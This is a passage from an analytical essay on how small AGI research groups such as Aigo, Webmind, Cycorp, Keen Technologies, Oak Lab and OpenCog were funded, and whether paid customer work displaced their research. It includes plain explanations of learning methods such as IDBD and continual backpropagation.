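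In *The Secret is Out*, Voss recalls that a dedicated AGI prototype performed impressively in several demonstrations in about 2019. Soon afterwards he turned to selling the technology to call centres. To make it reliable quickly, his engineers added many handwritten rules for language, logic and business procedures. He says he stepped into the narrow AI trap "with eyes wide open".

One of Aigo's biggest customers was 1-800-Flowers, an American group of gift companies. The work began with one question, "where's my order", on one company's online chat. It grew to about 100 applications across 12 companies and five channels, including telephone and text messages. Voss told Earley Information Science that the later channels were much easier to add because they all used the same system. This is some evidence that the system could be reused, though every application was a form of customer service.

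By 2024 Aigo had separate divisions for AGI and its commercial chatbot. Voss told InTechnology that the AGI system had vision, while the commercial one handled only text. Late that year the company turned back to AGI. Its engineers took the latest commercial engine, removed all the handwritten rules and specialised code, and restored vision and other kinds of perception. The commercial work had evidently given them a usable engine, but they discarded much of what they had written for customers.

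In February 2026 Voss was still promoting this plan in a talk. FUTO's announcement of the talk, *Beyond LLMs* (2026), describes the engine as a commercial success that Aigo is now upgrading to human-level intelligence. The team has 12 people, most of whom have worked on the project for at least eight years. About half are "AI psychologists", who design lessons and tests for the system. Voss says the system has reached roughly the language and reasoning ability of a three- or four-year-old child with less than ten person-years of work, and that the team is now working towards that of a five-year-old. He mentions in-house benchmarks and standard cognitive tests but gives no scores.

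Voss sees no fundamental problems left to solve and believes that about 50 more people could finish the job in 18 to 24 months. He is looking for a partner to pay for them. At $200,000 per person per year, two years of work would cost about $20 million, less than 2 percent of what Ineffable Intelligence raised in its first round. But years earlier, he had told Emerj that near-human AGI might be ready for the market in 18 months or three years.

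His technology has brought in more than $100 million in revenue from businesses. At the same assumed cost per person, that would pay the present team for about 40 years, but much of it must have been spent on serving those customers.

### Webmind

In New York in 1997, Goertzel founded the company that became Webmind. He planned to build a thinking machine and sell pieces of it along the way. A week after the company closed, he described what had happened in a long and unusually frank essay, *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams* (Goertzel, 2001).

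The first funding came in early 1998 from the family of Lisa Pazer, a co-founder and former Wall Street analyst, and was enough for only a few months. Pazer also suggested the first product. She had seen one group of analysts study price charts while another read the news, and she wanted a program that combined the two. The Market Predictor did this, and Goertzel says it did well in tests. But investors had met too many people who falsely claimed they could predict the markets, and the company struggled to sell it.

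Webmind next tried to pick out the useful messages on financial message boards, and then developed a program that sorted documents of any kind. Its customers included the American office of a Swiss bank. Webmind's scientists and engineers often spent weeks or months helping a customer use the program, and the company did not realise at first that it should charge for this help.

These products relied less and less on Webmind's thinking machine, the AI Engine. The Market Predictor had used the engine to analyse news, but the engineers found that a simpler program could do the job. The document sorter used only bits of the engine's code, along with other methods, so customers who bought the sorter were not testing the general system or giving it much to learn from.

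The company nonetheless grew to 130 people, 60 of them in Brazil. Pennachin, who managed the Brazilian team, had joined as a 21-year-old student after offering to work for a month without pay. The company raised money from readers of a *Wall Street Journal* article about it, from a small venture capital firm in Chicago, and from Andy Siciliano, a former head of foreign exchange at the bank UBS, who became chief executive in 1999. One of the venture capitalists told potential investors that they would have a good story for cocktail parties even if the machine failed.

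At Webmind, research seems to have displaced product development more than the reverse. The company had separate divisions for the two, according to its bankruptcy announcement (Webmind), but the AI Engine took a great deal of time and money. The programmers rebuilt its core from scratch in late 1999 and early 2000. A year later, all the modules worked together, but the system had more than 750,000 lines of code and hundreds of settings that affected each other, and it ran hundreds of times too slowly for serious teaching to begin. One of the Brazilian engineers then rewrote the most important parts in about 5,000 lines, which made Goertzel optimistic again.

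By then the internet boom had ended, and many of the companies that had wanted Webmind's products were laying off staff. A foreign media company pulled out of an investment after eight months of negotiations, and part of the replacement funding fell through. Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. Goertzel concluded that he should have hired better marketers, even if that meant losing some of his scientists. He also wished he had asked for five years of funding at the start, as companies that design computer chips sometimes do.

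Webmind is close to the example Voss and Jovanović need of a general system that was steadily improving when the money ran out, but the improvement was in the amount and quality of its code. Goertzel thought the AI Engine was three-quarters finished, and the company had expected to complete it by mid-2002. Nobody had yet been able to teach the engine, so it wasn't known whether it could learn.

### Novamente and Biomind

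A few Americans and a few dozen Brazilians went on working on the engine without pay. Some lived on savings or a spouse's income, and others had day jobs. In June 2001 about a dozen former employees, led by Goertzel, were looking for investors in a company that would sell software for analysing gene and protein data (Cognitive Bioscience (2001)). This plan led to Biomind. Also in 2001, Goertzel founded Novamente to continue the AGI work.

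Goertzel was chief executive of both Novamente and Biomind, Pennachin was chief technology officer of both, and Biomind's software used Novamente's AI engine. In a timeline of his life, Goertzel recalls that he moved from New Mexico to the Washington area in 2002 because someone there had offered Biomind a little money and wanted the company nearby (Goertzel).

Biomind licensed its software to the US Centers for Disease Control and to one of the National Institutes of Health, according to the Lifeboat Foundation's *Dr. Ben Goertzel*. Novamente worked for a wider range of customers. Conscious Robots' *Ben Goertzel* (2008) describes it as a software company of more than 20 people, with clients that included the defence contractor Northrop Grumman. *Goertzel CV May 2021* (2021) mentions more than 20 consulting contracts, including work on a website that measured the mood of financial news, search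 tools for US Army intelligence, and intelligent dogs for virtual worlds.

Some of these jobs were much closer to AGI research than others. A virtual dog has to perceive its surroundings, pursue goals and learn from its owner, while a program that decides whether a news story is optimistic needs none of these abilities. Goertzel's team also used the same kind of simulated world as the virtual dog's for its experiment with the game of fetch. Even so, Goertzel told Nason in an interview in *Ben Goertzel* that building narrow programs can teach researchers a lot.

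The contracts kept at least part of the team together for years after Webmind's collapse. In 2008 Goertzel released parts of Novamente's software as OpenCog, an open-source project that had support from elsewhere.

### Cyc

Lenat had worried that his plan to give a computer common sense would take longer than a lifetime with half a dozen graduate students at Stanford. In 1984, MCC, the Texas research consortium, offered him a much better arrangement. MIT Technology Review's *Cycorp* (2005) reports that for ten years the Cyc project had to report to MCC only once or twice a year.

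Cyc's staff wrote down, in formal logic, things that people know but rarely say, such as that parents are older than their children. From this rule and the facts that Anna is Ben's mother and Ben is 40, Cyc can infer that Anna is over 40. Lenat hoped that people would eventually enter enough of this knowledge for Cyc to learn the rest by reading.

In 1994 the project left MCC and became a company, Cycorp. It won its first large government contract two years later. By 2005 it had 54 employees, who owned all the shares, and it was profitable and free of debt. About half of its revenue came from US government agencies and the rest from companies. Most of the paid work involved connecting databases so that a customer could search several at once. For instance, if one database has a column for "clients" and another has one for "buyers", the software has to allow for the possibility that these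 are the same people.

Lenat told MIT Technology Review that "maybe 50 percent" of the funding moved Cyc in the direction it needed to go. If that proportion held from 1994 until his death in 2023, Cycorp did about 14 and a half years' worth of useful work in those 29 years. With the same income and no distractions, it could have reached its 2023 position in about 2008. But Cyc was still not generally intelligent in 2023. Paid work can therefore explain why the project was slow, but not why it fell short, unless another decade or so of the same research would have made the difference.

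Cycorp later looked for larger markets. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) describes how a company called Lucid was selling Cyc's technology to banks and hospitals that year. It worked with the Cleveland Clinic on a system to find patients for clinical studies and explain its choices. A doctor could type "Find patients with bacteria after a pericardial window" (an operation to drain fluid from around the heart). The staff had to add medical knowledge and build a new interface for this. These additions presumably made Cyc better at medicine, but they did not bring it closer to learning by itself.

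Customers also took priority over outside researchers. Cycorp released a small free version of Cyc called OpenCyc, and Lenat hoped hobbyists would add to it. A former employee who posts online as catpolice writes that efforts to revive OpenCyc or make Cyc more open tended to stop whenever there was project work to do.

Some people in the company saw that Cyc needed more than additional facts. Pennachin and Goertzel mention an internal project, CognitiveCyc, meant specifically to push the system towards AGI, but it evidently did not change the outcome.

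In a 2025 essay based on archival research, Yuxi Liu says that Cyc took $200 million and 2,000 person-years to grow to about 30 million assertions, and that the project failed (quoted in Tsai, 2025, *Obituary for Cyc*). Lenat repeatedly predicted a breakthrough that never came. The estimate of 2,000 person-years is plausible, since it equals 50 people working for 40 years.

Stephen Wolfram is more sympathetic in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023). Wolfram created the mathematical software Mathematica and has also spent decades putting knowledge into a form that computers can use. He "wholeheartedly" agrees with Lenat that an AI needs a great deal of built-in knowledge about the world, and he places Lenat's use of logic in a tradition going back to Aristotle and Leibniz. Ken Forbus, a computer scientist who used Cyc in his research, had defended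 Cyc in 2005 as imperfect and incomplete but broader than anything else available.

Wolfram's point is about what an AI needs, and Liu's is about what Cyc achieved, so both can be right. Large language models support Wolfram's point because they learned much common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it in logic. Voss told InTechnology that getting this knowledge into an AGI used to be one of his biggest worries, since teaching it would have taken thousands of person-years. He now expects to extract much of it from language models.

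### Vicarious

Vicarious raised much more money than the other companies, so it could wait longer for customers. Scott Phoenix founded it in 2010 with Dileep George, who had worked at Numenta, a company that develops AI based on the brain. Investors including Jeff Bezos, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Samsung put in $250 million, according to ChannelE2E's *Alphabet-Owned Intrinsic Acquires Robots-as-a-Service Company Vicarious*. That averages about $21 million a year over the company's life, compared with about $5 million a year for Cyc.

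Vicarious spent most of a decade trying to build superintelligence, according to *Import AI 293*, a newsletter by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2022). By February 2020 it had raised another $50 million, and the headline on its website was "Khosla Bets on AI for Robots That Handle Uncertainty" (Vicarious, 2020). It offered to automate factory and warehouse tasks that varied too much for ordinary industrial robots.

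In April 2022 Alphabet's robotics company, Intrinsic, bought the business for an undisclosed price. Phoenix and a team of engineers and business staff joined Intrinsic, while George and a smaller research group went to DeepMind (Intrinsic's *Mission momentum*). Intrinsic became part of Google in 2026, as The American Bazaar reports.

The move to robotics may have been a retreat from AGI, since investors eventually want a product to sell. But getting a robot to handle unfamiliar objects is also a sensible test of general learning, and the researchers who went to DeepMind joined a company that said it was building AGI. The public record does not show whether the robotics business slowed the research or the research had already stalled.

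### Whether paid work displaced the research

Voss and Goertzel both tried to protect their research by giving it a separate company or division. This separation was hard to maintain in a small organisation. A larger company can hire different people for research and customer work, but in a small one the people who understood the engine best were often the ones who could make it work for a customer. Webmind's scientists spent months on customers' data, and Aigo's engineers wrote rules for call centres.

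Work for a customer helps the research more when it makes the general system better at the next, different job. A company could measure this by counting the rules its engineers have to write for each new kind of customer. If they write 1,000 for a florist, 500 for a bank and 200 for a hospital, and the jobs are about equally difficult, the system is probably becoming more general. If they write 1,000 each time, the company is effectively a consulting firm with some shared software. None of these companies appears to have published such figures.

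Commercial secrecy also makes their progress hard to judge. Novamente's software was proprietary until Goertzel released parts of it, and most of what outsiders know about Aigo's abilities comes from Voss.

Paid work helped companies survive. Webmind depended mainly on investors and lasted four years, while Cycorp had been taking contracts for more than 25 years when Lenat died. Without customers, Cycorp might have had no research budget after MCC's support ended, rather than half of one, so Lenat's estimate does not show that he was wrong to take the contracts.

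These are only a few cases, and most of the accounts come from founders, who may find it easier to blame customers or a stock-market crash than the design. The sample is also biased in the other direction, because a company that gives up on AGI to concentrate on its product may stop calling itself an AGI company. Such companies are the easiest to overlook, though they would be the clearest examples of displacement.

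A better test would compare companies that had similar designs and budgets but differed in whether they had customers. DeepMind and OpenAI started without products and got much further than Cyc or Aigo, but they also used different methods and eventually had far more money. Their success does not show that Cyc or Aigo would have done as well without customers who wanted a database tool or a chatbot.

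## AGI groups paid for by founders, donors and volunteers

A group that has no customers can spend all its time on general intelligence. If Voss and Jovanović are right about incentives, such a group should drift into narrow work less often than companies such as Aigo and Cycorp. Several groups have tried this, relying on a rich founder, on volunteers and people who bought cryptocurrency, or on investors willing to wait for a product.

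### Numenta and GoodAI

Jeff Hawkins, who designed the PalmPilot, an early handheld computer, started Numenta in California in 2005. He wanted to work out how the brain learns and build machines that learn the same way. His co-founders were Donna Dubinsky, who had run Palm, and Dileep George, who later left and helped found Vicarious.

Hawkins's theory is about the neocortex, the folded outer layer of the brain, which contains many thousands of similar columns of neurons. He thinks each column learns its own models of whole objects, including where their features are, and that the columns vote on what an object is. Suppose a blindfolded person touches something with two fingers. One feels a curved rim, which could belong to a mug, a bowl or a jar, and the other feels a handle, which could belong to a mug, a jug or a pan. Only a mug fits both. The person could also identify the mug by moving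 one finger around it, but this would take longer.

Numenta released its main software as open-source code in 2013. To earn income, it also developed Grok, a program that monitored computer servers for unusual behaviour. Its engineers later made ordinary neural networks run faster by applying the idea that only a few of the brain's neurons are active at once. In 2023 the company was offering software that ran large language models on standard processors. This work was useful but did little to test whether cortical columns vote.

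In 2024 Hawkins returned to the theory with the Thousand Brains Project, which had some support from the Gates Foundation and soon became a separate nonprofit. Its program, Monty, recognises household objects in a simulation by moving a sensor over them, and anyone can use or change the code.

GoodAI began in Prague in 2014 with $10 million from Marek Rosa, whose studio, Keen Software House (unrelated to Keen Technologies), makes the game Space Engineers. At $200,000 per person per year, that would pay for 50 person-years of work, and Rosa could add more money as long as his games sold.

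The company changed its methods several times. Its first well-known product was Brain Simulator, a free program for building and testing networks of learning modules. In 2019 it proposed Badger, a design in which many small "experts" follow the same learned rules but have different memories, and solve problems by exchanging messages. After large language models improved, GoodAI worked on giving them long-term memory, published a test of that memory, and developed a game whose characters run on language models.

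A game is much narrower than the general problem of long-term memory. No customer asked Rosa for the game, but he had been making games for years and presumably enjoyed it. A founder's interests can evidently influence a project about as much as a customer's.

Fitzgerald and colleagues counted Numenta's approach and GoodAI as active AGI projects in 2020.

### Keen Technologies

John Carmack could have paid for his AGI company himself. He co-founded id Software, which made Doom and Quake, and was later chief technology officer of Oculus, a virtual-reality company that Facebook bought for $2 billion. According to Dallas Innovates' *Legendary Dallas Innovator John Carmack Raises $20M for Artificial General Intelligence Startup*, he first planned to study AGI as a "Victorian gentleman scientist", following his own interests with his own money.

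In August 2022 Carmack took $20 million from other people instead of relying on his own money. He said that having their money at risk would make him more disciplined and determined. Voss blames outside pressure for pushing AGI projects into narrow work, while Carmack worried about having too little outside pressure. Both could be right, because investors who want serious research exert a different kind of pressure from customers who want a working telephone line.

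Keen's investors included Sequoia Capital, the chip designer Jim Keller, and Stripe's co-founder Patrick Collison. In Dallas Innovates' *John Carmack’s New Holy Grail*, Bryan Chambers of Capital Factory, a Texas firm that also invested, called such investments "total moonshot" bets. He expected any progress to help other AGI researchers even if Keen failed.

When Keen started, Carmack worked in an upstairs office at his house in Dallas and rented computers for larger experiments. He hired one engineer, Gloria Kennickell, and his brother Peter, who looked after the finances from Kansas City. Carmack thought AGI was about half a dozen insights away and gave Keen a 60 percent chance of some initial success by 2030.

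In September 2023 Richard Sutton began working with Keen, while keeping his posts at the University of Alberta and at Amii, an AI institute in Edmonton. According to Amii's *John Carmack & Rich Sutton Partner to Accelerate AGI Development* (2023), Carmack and Sutton aimed to have a genuine AI prototype by 2030. By 2025 Keen had six researchers, including Carmack, Sutton and Khurram Javed, a former student of Sutton's.

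Keen's $20 million would pay six people $200,000 a year each for more than 16 years. At $1 million each, which is more realistic for famous researchers, it would last a little over three years. Spending on computing power would shorten either period.

In his slides for a 2025 talk, Keen Technologies' *Research Directions*, Carmack describes the company's work as "research, not product" and explains why he avoided large language models, which he thought could "know everything without learning anything". Developers usually shuffle a language model's training data so that each batch resembles the whole, whereas an animal has to learn from each experience as it happens.

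Carmack had expected to use virtual worlds, games and large amounts of video. The first misstep he lists is starting at too low a level. Amii's *Keen Technologies Research Directions* (2025) describes a robot he had built by then that played a real Atari console, using a camera to see the screen and a mechanical device to move the joystick.

He thought researchers had become too comfortable with simulations that pause until the program acts. A real console keeps running, so if it draws 60 frames a second and the program needs a fifth of a second to decide, 12 frames pass before the joystick moves. The program also has to cope with glare on the screen and a joystick that may not respond exactly the same way every time.

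Playing Atari games is a narrow task, but working on it doesn't necessarily mean Keen fell into the narrow AI trap. If Carmack's team wrote a strategy for each game, the intelligence would be the team's rather than the program's. If the same program could learn a new game after somebody changed the cartridge, the games would test general learning, though only within one family of tasks.

### Why Sutton left to found Oak Lab

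On 13 July 2026 Sutton and Javed announced that they were leaving Keen to start Oak Lab. In *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* (Nichols, 2026), Sutton says that both companies believe in reinforcement learning and in intelligence that comes from experience, but that he thought current deep-learning methods needed "fundamentally new ideas". Although Keen had no customers to distract its researchers, it lost two of the six in Carmack's slides, apparently over a difference in methods.

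Oak Lab is in Toronto, according to The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents*. In November it announced an investment round led by Sequoia Capital, Radical Ventures and Amplify Partners. The amount is undisclosed (Nichols, 2026, *Richard Sutton’s Oak Lab receives investment from Radical Ventures, Sequoia Capital*). Sequoia has therefore backed both Keen and the company that two of Keen's researchers left to found.

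Long before he had this money, Sutton wrote *The Alberta Plan for AI Research* (2022) with Bowling and Pilarski. The paper sets out a five-to-ten-year programme aimed at understanding intelligence. The second of its 12 steps is continual deep learning, in which a neural network keeps learning throughout its lifetime, and the later steps are mostly about forming abstractions and planning with them.

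Sutton and Javed justify this plan with what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is far more complex than any agent, if only because it contains many other agents. On this view, nobody can teach a machine everything in advance. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, an interview with two of their investors, Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. Human experts would have to work out which artificial data to train it on, but the drone would not depend on those experts if it learned from its own flights.

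One interviewer objected that self-driving car companies train successfully in simulations. Javed replied that teams of engineers have to keep comparing the simulation with real roads and correcting it, and that he wants the machine to do this itself. His reply describes internal intelligence well, but it doesn't show that simulations are a mistake, because a company that can sell a million cars can afford the engineers.

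### How Oak Lab hopes to make learning continual

A network that learns one new thing can lose much of what it learned before, because training changes numbers that its older abilities also depend on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Companies can reduce the problem by collecting examples from many users and training on them together. Javed says that Cursor, a coding tool, updates its autocomplete model this way. But someone who wants to teach a model one personal skill has only one stream of examples.

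Sutton's first remedy is to give each weight, or adjustable number in the network, its own step size, which determines how much one example can change that weight. Weights that matter to old abilities could then stay nearly constant while others change quickly. The network has to learn the step sizes as well as the weights.

Suppose a program predicts how many umbrellas a shop will sell, using two inputs: whether it is raining and the result of a coin toss. Both inputs are 1 on a rainy day when the coin lands heads. The program predicts 6 sales, the shop sells 10, and the error is 4. The usual rule changes each weight by

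step size × error × input.

With a step size of 0.1, both weights rise by 0.4, even though the coin has nothing to do with umbrellas. Over many days the coin's weight moves up and down at random, which makes the predictions worse.

In 1992 Sutton published an algorithm called IDBD that can learn to ignore the coin. For each weight it keeps h, a fading record of recent changes. It writes the step size as e to the power β, and after each example it adds

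θ × error × input × h

to β, where θ is a small constant. If the latest change is in the same direction as the recent ones, the weight should have been moving faster, so the step size rises. If the changes keep reversing, the step size falls. With θ = 0.01, h = 0.5 and an error of 4, β rises by 0.02 and the step size by about 2 percent. A hundred such changes would multiply it by 7.4, and a hundred in the opposite direction would divide it by 7.4. The coin's weight therefore soon stops moving much.

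The original algorithm was for simple predictions like this one. Oak Lab's first research post introduces NetworkIDBD, a version for neural networks. According to The Next Web's *The father of reinforcement learning is leaving Carmack*, NetworkIDBD learned the real pattern in the lab's own tests, while standard training also learned the noise. A method that works well in such tests can still fail in a network with a trillion weights.

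The second remedy addresses a different problem. A network trained for a long time can become worse at learning anything new. When Sutton's group at Alberta trained a network to tell pairs of image categories apart, one pair after another, its accuracy fell from 89 percent on an early pair to 77 percent on the 2,000th. Ordinary training gives a network random weights only at the start, and this variety gradually runs out. The group's method, continual backpropagation, keeps replacing a few of the least useful artificial neurons with new ones that have random weights. It retains the new neurons that become useful through training.

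Javed thinks both ideas could work in large language models, but developers would have to train a new model from scratch. If it worked, such a model could acquire skills that are hard to put into notes. He compares this to what happens when people lose their sense of where their limbs are. At first they can't walk, but over two or three years they can relearn how by watching their feet.

For abstractions, Sutton proposes a cycle of five steps, which he lists in the abstract of a talk at MIT CSAIL, the university's computer science and AI laboratory. A kitchen robot could go through them like this:

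1. It creates a new feature, such as "holding a cup".
2. It sets itself the problem of making that feature true.
3. It learns to pick up a cup by trial and error.
4. It learns a model of the result, for example that picking up a cup takes four seconds and leaves one hand occupied.
5. It uses the model to plan, and puts down the plate it is carrying before it reaches for the cup.

"Holding a cup" can then become part of a larger skill, such as making tea. The first step is the difficult one, because a robot could invent millions of useless features, such as "standing 40 centimetres from a spoon". Sutton acknowledges that nobody can tell the robot in advance which features are right, since that depends on the world it lives in.

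Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts, roughly what a human brain uses. Javed concedes that this is impossible now, since just storing the weights would probably take more than 20 watts, but he expects it to be possible in five to ten years. Sutton assumes that computers become twice as efficient every 18 months. At that rate, efficiency would improve a hundredfold in ten years, so the lab would need a design that runs on 2,000 watts today. In five years it would improve only tenfold, so the design would have to run on 200 watts today. If efficiency doubled every 30 months instead, it would improve 16-fold in ten years.

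The plan may also be going slowly. Four years after the Alberta Plan, Sutton still hoped to achieve the second of its 12 steps "in the next couple years". Researchers can work on several steps at once, so some later ones may already be under way, but he considers the second step almost the most important because it would make many of the others possible.

Javed's explanation of why larger companies haven't done this work is close to Voss's. A new method will almost certainly perform worse at first, and he thinks the big laboratories are too committed to their products to accept that. He, Sutton and their investors all have reason to want this explanation to be true. The large companies may instead have tried similar ideas and found them disappointing. Javed says that many researchers explored related methods between 2016 and 2018, though in a more limited setting.

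### OpenCog, Hyperon and the token sale

Since 2008, OpenCog, the open-source successor to Novamente, has had to manage volunteers, who can't be fired or easily told what to do. It has also relied on grants, paid staff and students supported by Google's Summer of Code.

The design has a shared memory called the AtomSpace, which stores concepts and the links between them, with numbers for how true and how important each one is. Separate programs for reasoning, learning and attention read from it and write to it. For instance, if the reasoning program has a million facts and can't check every combination, the attention program can select the hundred that matter now. Goertzel calls this cooperation between programs "cognitive synergy" and thinks general intelligence requires it.

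Working alone, one programmer who joined in about 2008 built a system that answered questions by passing text through a chain of modules and using common-sense facts from OpenCyc. IBM had more than 100 programmers working on Watson, which had a broadly similar structure and won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* Meanwhile, Goertzel had a team making a talking virtual dog.

Between about 2012 and 2014, the programmer concluded that this kind of design would not lead to AGI, because it depended on collections of handwritten knowledge that nobody could complete or rid of errors. He was still contributing in 2021, but he and Goertzel were building quite different things and disagreed about which was right. He thought any 50 AGI researchers would disagree just as much, which made it hard to agree on a plan or raise money for one.

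A company would probably have made one of them change course or leave. OpenCog could let both continue, so neither had to abandon an idea too early. But this left a project with few programmers even fewer for each design.

Goertzel found a new source of money in December 2017, when SingularityNET sold about $36 million of cryptocurrency tokens in roughly a minute. People could use the tokens to buy and sell AI services on SingularityNET's platform, and many buyers presumably also hoped the price would rise. Buyers had less formal control than venture capitalists would have had, because they did not get shares in a company. But if an organisation keeps some of its own tokens to pay for research, its budget depends on their price. An 80 percent fall would reduce a $20 million reserve to $4 million, regardless of how the research was going.

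SingularityNET has spent some of its money on Hyperon, a redesign of OpenCog, which had grown over many years and was difficult to extend. Hyperon has a new programming language, MeTTa, whose programs are stored in the AtomSpace like any other knowledge, so a program can examine and partly rewrite itself or another program. The AtomSpace can also be spread over many computers. In 2024 SingularityNET began to merge its token with those of two other projects, Fetch.ai and Ocean Protocol.

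The token sale gave Goertzel time to rebuild the foundations in Hyperon, work that Novamente's consulting clients would hardly have paid for. But Webmind's investors had also paid for a complete rewrite. In both cases, it is much easier to show that the new code is better than to show that it brings AGI closer.

### Ndea and the Sentient Foundation

François Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, founded Ndea in 2024 with Mike Knoop, a co-founder of the software company Zapier. Y Combinator's *Ndea* lists a team of 15 and describes the company as entirely focused on AGI. The company aims to combine deep learning with program synthesis, in which a computer searches for a program that fits a few examples.

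Suppose the examples turn 3 into 7, 5 into 11, and 10 into 21. The short program "double the number and add one" fits them all, and it turns 1,000 into 2,001 without further training. Finding such a program is difficult because there are so many candidates to search. A language with 20 operations has 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, sequences of ten operations. This is the combinatorial explosion that Lighthill complained about.

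A neural network can help by predicting which operations are likely. If it narrows each step of a ten-step program to three operations, only 3¹⁰, or 59,049, sequences remain, and a computer can check them quickly. But if the three include the correct operation only 95 percent of the time, the search will find the program about 60 percent of the time (0.95 to the tenth power). The method therefore needs a very accurate network, or a way to widen the search when it fails.

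Ndea does have investors. Y Combinator, a start-up investor that usually puts $500,000 into each company, accepted Ndea for its Winter 2026 programme. If each person costs $200,000 a year, $500,000 would pay 15 people for two months, so most of Ndea's money must have come from elsewhere. The company also plans to commercialise the inventions that its AI makes. This plan is much less distracting than selling a chatbot, because Ndea will have nothing to sell until the research works.

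Grants are another way to fund AGI work without relying on customers, but projects outside universities have seldom received large ones. On 23 June 2026 the Sentient Foundation, a nonprofit that wants AGI to be open and decentralised, promised $42 million to people who build it in the open. Turner (2026) writes in *Sentient Foundation launches $42M program to back open-source AGI builders* that open-source developers have often struggled to get the financial support available to proprietary AI.

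The Sentient Foundation's programme has two parts, according to 中华网's *Sentient基金会承诺投入4200万美元，推进开源通用人工智能发展* (2026). Researchers, independent developers and people who maintain open-source software can apply for grants. They keep ownership of their work, and the foundation takes no shares. Start-ups can apply for investment instead. The foundation judges applicants on technical ability, openness, long-term potential and effect on the wider developer community. Applicants must make at least one important component open, but they don't have to publish everything.

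The foundation chose the number 42 because it is the answer to "life, the universe and everything" in a novel by Douglas Adams. A budget of $42 million would pay for 210 person-years at $200,000 each, which is a lot for groups the size of OpenCog. Ineffable Intelligence raised 26 times as much in one funding round.

The foundation's money may not go to many AGI projects in the usual sense. Its examples of successful open-source AI include Ollama and llama.cpp, which are useful tools for running language models on personal computers but not plans for building a general mind. A project's open component also has to contribute to its value and adoption, so an unusual new cognitive architecture with very few users could struggle to qualify. If the foundation wants to support work that others neglect, it will have to accept some applicants whose software almost nobody uses yet.

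### Deadlines, disagreements and staying in business

None of these arrangements removes deadlines altogether. Carmack set himself a target of 2030. Oak Lab expects to need five to ten years, which panellists at GoodAI's 2018 conference said is also how long venture capitalists are willing to wait. Volunteers have the most freedom from deadlines, but they usually need another job.

Having no customers doesn't guarantee that staff will stay. Keen lost a third of its researchers, while the OpenCog programmer stayed for at least 13 years despite a basic disagreement. At Aigo, which has customers, most of the team has stayed for at least eight years. In these few cases, loyalty to a particular idea looks at least as important as the source of the money.

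Groups without customers lose one source of criticism. A florist will complain if a chatbot can't find an order, but nobody outside the group has to care whether its theory of the neocortex works. Outsiders can still test Monty and OpenCog, whose code is public, and Sutton's group published continual backpropagation in *Nature*. Oak Lab, however, plans to grow slowly to perhaps 15 people and to hire those who already share its founders' view. This should prevent another split like the one at Keen, but colleagues may be slow to notice if the founders are wrong.

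Projects that depend on a founder are vulnerable if the founder loses interest. Before Keen, Carmack ran a rocket company, Armadillo Aerospace, alongside his software career. He closed it when it wasn't succeeding, and later decided that he hadn't been committed enough. Numenta and OpenCog have lasted much longer than Webmind, but so did Cycorp, which relied on contracts for funding.

### Whether they stayed on general problems

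| Group | Main source of money | Original subject | Other work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numenta | Hawkins and other investors | How the neocortex learns | Monitoring servers, faster neural networks |
| GoodAI | Rosa's games business | Systems that keep acquiring skills | Memory for language models, a game |
| Keen Technologies | $20 million from investors | Learning from experience | Atari games, as a test |
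| OpenCog | Grants and volunteers, later a token sale | Reasoning, learning and attention in one system | Question answering, virtual animals |
| Oak Lab | Venture capital | Continual learning and abstraction | None announced |

Keen and OpenCog mostly stayed on general problems, and Oak Lab is too new to count. Numenta spent some years developing products before returning to general problems, while GoodAI moved partly towards a game. These groups kept to such problems more than the companies in the previous section did, as Voss and Jovanović would predict.

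But people who refuse customers are probably more committed to AGI than people who accept them, and might have resisted distraction anyway. Comparing the same people under different funding arrangements is more informative. Hawkins had much the same theory in 2023 and 2025. While the work on it belonged to a company seeking income, some of the engineers worked on speeding up other people's language models. Once the work had its own nonprofit, the staff could concentrate on Monty. Goertzel's consultants measured the mood of financial news for Novamente's clients, and the token sale later let him rebuild OpenCog's foundations.

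Both cases support the incentive explanation, at least for what researchers work on from day to day. The evidence is imperfect because Hawkins and Goertzel chose when to change arrangements, and may have done so because they already wanted to return to the theory. The most damaging disagreements, over deep learning at Keen and handwritten knowledge at OpenCog, were about how to build a general system. Researchers would have had to settle those even with unlimited money and no customers.

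## Whether small groups lacked money or workable methods

Voss thinks about 50 more people could finish his AGI within two years, and Goertzel wished he had asked Webmind's investors for five years of funding at the start. If money was the main obstacle, well-funded projects using the small groups' ideas should have succeeded, or at least improved steadily as their budgets grew. If the groups lacked workable methods, extra money would mostly have produced larger systems that still couldn't learn an unfamiliar job.

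The two obstacles are hard to separate completely, because a group may need money to find out which of its methods work. But Cyc spent about $200 million and Vicarious raised $250 million, and neither produced general intelligence. A European project had more money than both combined.

### The Human Brain Project

The EU launched the Human Brain Project in October 2013. It was supposed to build computing tools for brain research and, according to the original proposal, "ultimately to emulate the computational capabilities of the brain". Its founder, Henry Markram, said it could simulate the human brain at the level of individual cells within a decade. Many neuroscientists doubted this from the start. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, thinks the project might not have got its funding without such an ambitious goal.

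The Human Brain Project expected €1 billion and received €607 million. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* reports that €406 million of this came from the EU, and the project's own *Pioneering Digital Neuroscience* confirms that the total includes partners' contributions. The EU's share was about 200 times what it gave HUMANOBS, the project behind AERA's main demonstration.

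In 2014 Markram and the two other members of the executive committee cut much of the research on cognitive neuroscience, which studies how the brain produces abilities such as memory and language, and a network of 18 laboratories left. Neuroscientists protested in an *Open message to the European Commission concerning the Human Brain Project* (2014), which said that many laboratories had refused to join because the approach was too narrow. About 800 people signed, according to Science|Business' *Europe’s €1B Human Brain Project needs urgent reform, report says*. A mediation committee told the project to choose achievable goals and bring cognitive research back, and in February 2015 the board voted to replace the executive committee. Markram said that some neuroscientists "were not ready to be united under a single vision".

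*Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment* (Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues, 2024), a report prepared for the European Commission, gives a very favourable account of the project's results. The project's scientists produced more than 3,000 publications, a detailed digital atlas of the brain, and EBRAINS, an online collection of data and tools that thousands of researchers use. They also improved two kinds of computer that imitate networks of neurons. A trial with 356 patients is testing whether personalised brain models can make epilepsy surgery more successful.

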